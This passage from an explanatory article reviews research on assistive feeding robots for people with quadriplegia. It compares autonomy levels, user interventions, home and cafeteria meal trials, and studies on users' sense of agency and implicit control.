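If the robot fails a quarter of the time and each failure wastes 30 seconds, asking the user for help saves time only if it takes less than 10 seconds. In a later study, Nanavati and colleagues timed people picking out a piece of food on a camera image. Those who used a finger or stylus typically took about 6 seconds, a man with a mouth joystick took 10, and a man with voice control took 22. On these figures, the robot should ask people who can tap a screen for help, but ask the man with voice control only when something goes wrong.

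The 30-second limit is only an example. Picking a point on an image by voice is also unusually slow, and a labelled button would be quicker. Still, nobody can judge how much time or effort a decision takes without knowing which device the user has.

P4's rule also requires the robot to detect its own failures. During one meal that Nanavati and colleagues recorded, the robot registered an error three times after bringing the food close enough to eat, and once after picking up a piece successfully. Each of these false alarms would have led to an unnecessary question.

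### A robot that users can interrupt

Nanavati and colleagues, including Srinivasa, presented their newer robot in March 2025. Two men with quadriplegia helped design it and are among the authors. One was Tyler Schrenk, who had told Thompson about wheelchair users' wish for more autonomy. After Schrenk died in 2023, his friend Jonathan Ko took over.

Schrenk and the researchers listed what can go wrong during a meal, such as the user coughing or the robot failing to see the user's face. Schrenk pointed out that users could solve many of these problems themselves if they could repeat a movement, steer the arm or adjust the robot to their surroundings.

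To start a bite, the user taps a piece of food in the live camera image. An image-recognition model proposes three outlines, and the user picks one or taps again. The robot then chooses how to skewer the food, lifts it and waits. The user tells the robot when to approach and, after eating, when to withdraw.

In the 2020 study, the robot at low autonomy asked the user about skewering and transfer angles. It no longer does, but the user now picks the exact piece of food and decides when the fork leaves.

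Users can also switch on automatic steps. After picking up food, for instance, the robot can use its depth camera to estimate the probability that something is on the fork. If the estimate stays at 0.75 or above for three seconds, the arm moves to the user's face. If it stays at 0.25 or below, the arm returns to the plate. Otherwise the robot waits for the user. This resembles P4's proposal, except that the robot waits for the user when it is uncertain, possibly before anything has gone wrong.

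While the arm is moving, the user can pause it and then resume, go back or steer it directly. This design, called *variable autonomy*, lets the user change the level of control during the task. According to Nanavati and colleagues, users of the 2020 robot could stop it but not restart it.

### Six people, one meal each

Ko was one of six people who each ate a whole meal with this robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The researchers left out direct steering and most of the settings, so they tested only the simpler ways to intervene during these meals.

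Across all six meals, the robot picked up food in 75% of attempts, and only one person's robot reached the laboratory's 80% target. Success depended heavily on the food. One man's robot picked up 16 of 17 pieces of sandwich but only 4 of 17 strawberries. He asked the researchers to switch to vertical skewering for the strawberries, an option the 2020 robot would have offered him on its screen.

Median times per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Four of the five participants other than Ko named speed as the most important thing to improve.

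The man with voice control ate the slowest. He could not give commands while he was chewing or while anyone was talking, so the fork often stayed at his face after he had taken the food. Once he talked for about two minutes before he noticed the fork and sent it away. A woman using a tablet forgot that she had to press a button and left the fork at her mouth for about a minute. Automatic withdrawal would have helped both of them, but the researchers did not offer it in these meals.

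Before the meal, participants rated statements about eating with their caregivers. Afterwards, they rated the same statements about eating with the robot. The table shows how many of the six gave the higher rating to eating with their caregivers and how many to eating with the robot.

| Statement | Robot higher | Same | Caregiver higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I get my next bite when I want it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
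| I decide what food comes next | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I feel a sense of independence | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I am confident that I will remain safe | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Five of the six participants still agreed that they felt confident of their safety with the robot, and the sixth was neutral. The researchers ran no significance tests, which was sensible with only six people.

Apart from missed food, 71 problems came up, and users solved 47 of them without help. One man accounted for 22 of those 47, and most of his were unwanted windows opening on his phone. The man with voice control solved 8 of his 9 problems, often by pressing "retry". A woman with a stylus solved only 2 of 12. Her robot's force sensor kept failing and its fork slipped out of line, and no button in the app could fix either. (The paper's text seems to swap the percentages for the voice-control and stylus users, but its table and meal logs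 agree on the counts.)

Even the emergency button was not completely reliable. When the arm made a very large movement during Ko's meal, he pressed the button and the robot stopped at once. When the same thing happened to another man, a researcher pressed the button but it had no effect, so a colleague had to shut down the software.

### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days, eating two meals a day with all the controls available. Without his help, the robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth in six of the ten meals and picked up at least 80% in five. He steered it when it couldn't do these steps by itself.

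In some lighting, the robot was so bad at finding Ko's face that he did not want it "nearing my eyes". He could steer the fork to his mouth himself, but this took many separate movements and could be tiring. He found a solution the researchers had not anticipated. He changed the arm's waiting position so that a single joint could swing the fork straight to his mouth, and after that he needed to press only one button.

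He also mixed steering with automatic movement when picking up food. Sometimes he moved the arm to a better starting point and let the robot continue. At other times he let the robot position the fork, then paused it and skewered the food himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept failing and he had been unable to take over.

But Ko did not want to control everything. The robot plans its movements around a model of the user's body, chair and table, and the researchers discussed ways he could adjust this model. "Totally automate that", he said. "Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." Nanavati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that future users must be able to customise the model, because the ready-made versions were too limited. But Ko's reaction suggests he would rather have the robot build a better one.

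Ko ate while watching television and while a caregiver did laundry. He could not eat while working, partly because he had to watch the robot. He expected caregivers to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and thought that would be reasonable. His experience is encouraging, but he helped design the robot, and researchers were there at every meal.

### Choosing, commanding and intervening

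Ko's meals show why the number of decisions per bite is a poor measure of control. He decided what should happen, usually left the steps to the robot, and intervened when it struggled. P1 had also wanted to choose without commanding each step, so counting only commands would understate how much both men cared about control.

If users can intervene instead of commanding each step, they don't have to press any buttons when everything goes well. But watching the fork in case it goes wrong still takes effort and attention, as Ko found when he tried to do his job over breakfast.

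### Does autonomy make people feel less in control?

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events the *sense of agency*. Collier and colleagues measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward objects. They do not report whether any participants had disabilities, and they warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. The system combined the user's command with its own:

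$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\,a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{user}}$$

The user steered at $\alpha = 0$, and the robot steered at $\alpha = 1$. The formula set only the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, so even at $\alpha = 1$ people could stop the arm by letting go, but they could not choose its path.

Participants tried five values of $\alpha$ without knowing which was which. After each, they rated their agreement with statements such as that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". As $\alpha$ rose, the ratings fell and the arm's path became shorter. The trade-off is not absolute, because in some trials with a high $\alpha$ the path was nearly direct and the agency score was still above neutral.

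Collier and colleagues suggest that people lose their sense of agency when the arm visibly departs from their command. If a user pushes 40 degrees away from the robot's preferred direction and both commands are equally strong, the arm moves 20 degrees off the user's course at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 40 degrees off at $\alpha = 1$. If the user pushes in the robot's preferred direction, the arm follows the command at every value of $\alpha$. Ratings were lower when the angle was larger, but because raising $\alpha$ tends to increase the angle, the study cannot show whether the angle or $\alpha$ itself affected the ratings.

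The participants then chose $\alpha$ themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. In 54% of 192 trials, the average setting stayed at or near 0.5, and in two thirds of the trials nobody changed the setting during the task. As the authors acknowledge, this may reflect the default more than what people wanted. The extreme settings are more informative. The average was near 1 in 20% of trials and at 0 in only 5%, so some people evidently chose a lot of help even though help tended to weaken the feeling of control.

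Yang and colleagues asked whether it also matters who is behind the robot. They surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, again without reporting disabilities. Participants read descriptions of four household robots and rated how much agency they would feel with each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers' statistical model gives

$$S = 3.37 - 0.87A - 2.00T + 0.98AT$$

where $A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and $T$ is 1 if a third party programs or operates it. Otherwise they are 0. A further 1.25 points apply if the user trusts the third party.

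The predicted score is 3.4 for a robot that the user steers and 2.5 for an autonomous robot that the user has taught. It is 1.5 for an autonomous robot that its manufacturer programmed and 1.4 for a robot that a remote operator steers, so autonomy makes almost no difference to the score once a third party is involved. This may help explain why all six people in the 2025 study felt more independent with a robot than with a caregiver, although Yang and colleagues did not ask about caregivers.

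They conclude that letting users program a robot preserves their sense of agency. However, the description of that robot also said that users could take over with a controller, which may explain part of its score. That score, 2.5, is also below the middle of the scale.

People's preferences depended on how risky the task was. They favoured the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine. For these riskier tasks, they ranked the fully autonomous robot last. Ko made a similar choice when he took over because the fork might come too close to his eyes.

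### Control without commands

A feeding robot could also respond to what the user is already doing. Gupta and colleagues, who call this *implicit control*, analysed comments from two experiments. Only 2 of the 43 participants had motor impairments.

In the first experiment, 17 people wore glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picked up chewing and speech. The robot waited while they were busy and approached when they seemed ready. They compared this robot with one that waited for an open mouth and one that ran on a timer. In the second experiment, a camera tracked the faces and head movements of 26 people, and the robot adjusted its speed and how close it came.

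Many participants felt they were influencing the robot even though they gave it no commands. One of the two participants with impairments said, "I'm in control of the meal". Of the comments about the robot's responsiveness, 11 of 15 in the first experiment and 13 of 15 in the second linked it to feeling in control. The second figure needs some caution because the researchers asked only which robot people would choose and why, and inferred the feeling of control from the answers.

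A few people preferred to open their mouths because that gave the robot a clear signal. Others found that the glasses missed their chewing, or felt they had to sit unnaturally still. They had to watch the robot again, which cancelled some of the benefit.

One participant in the second experiment felt able to stop the robot with facial reactions, but that feeling could be wrong when the user most needs the robot to stop. Gupta and colleagues accept that a robot may also need an explicit safety override, which seems essential when it is holding a fork.

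For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities who need help with meals to imagine eating at a restaurant with a robot and to illustrate the scene with an image generator. The participants wanted the robot to help with things like raising a glass for a toast, but only when they told it to. One suggested red, yellow and green lights to show what the robot was about to do, which would give the user time to object.

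Nobody in that study ate with a robot, so the ideas are untested. But one woman described needs that a fixed level of autonomy cannot meet. She could press the buttons herself on a good day, but would want more help choosing when she was tired or her hand was sore.
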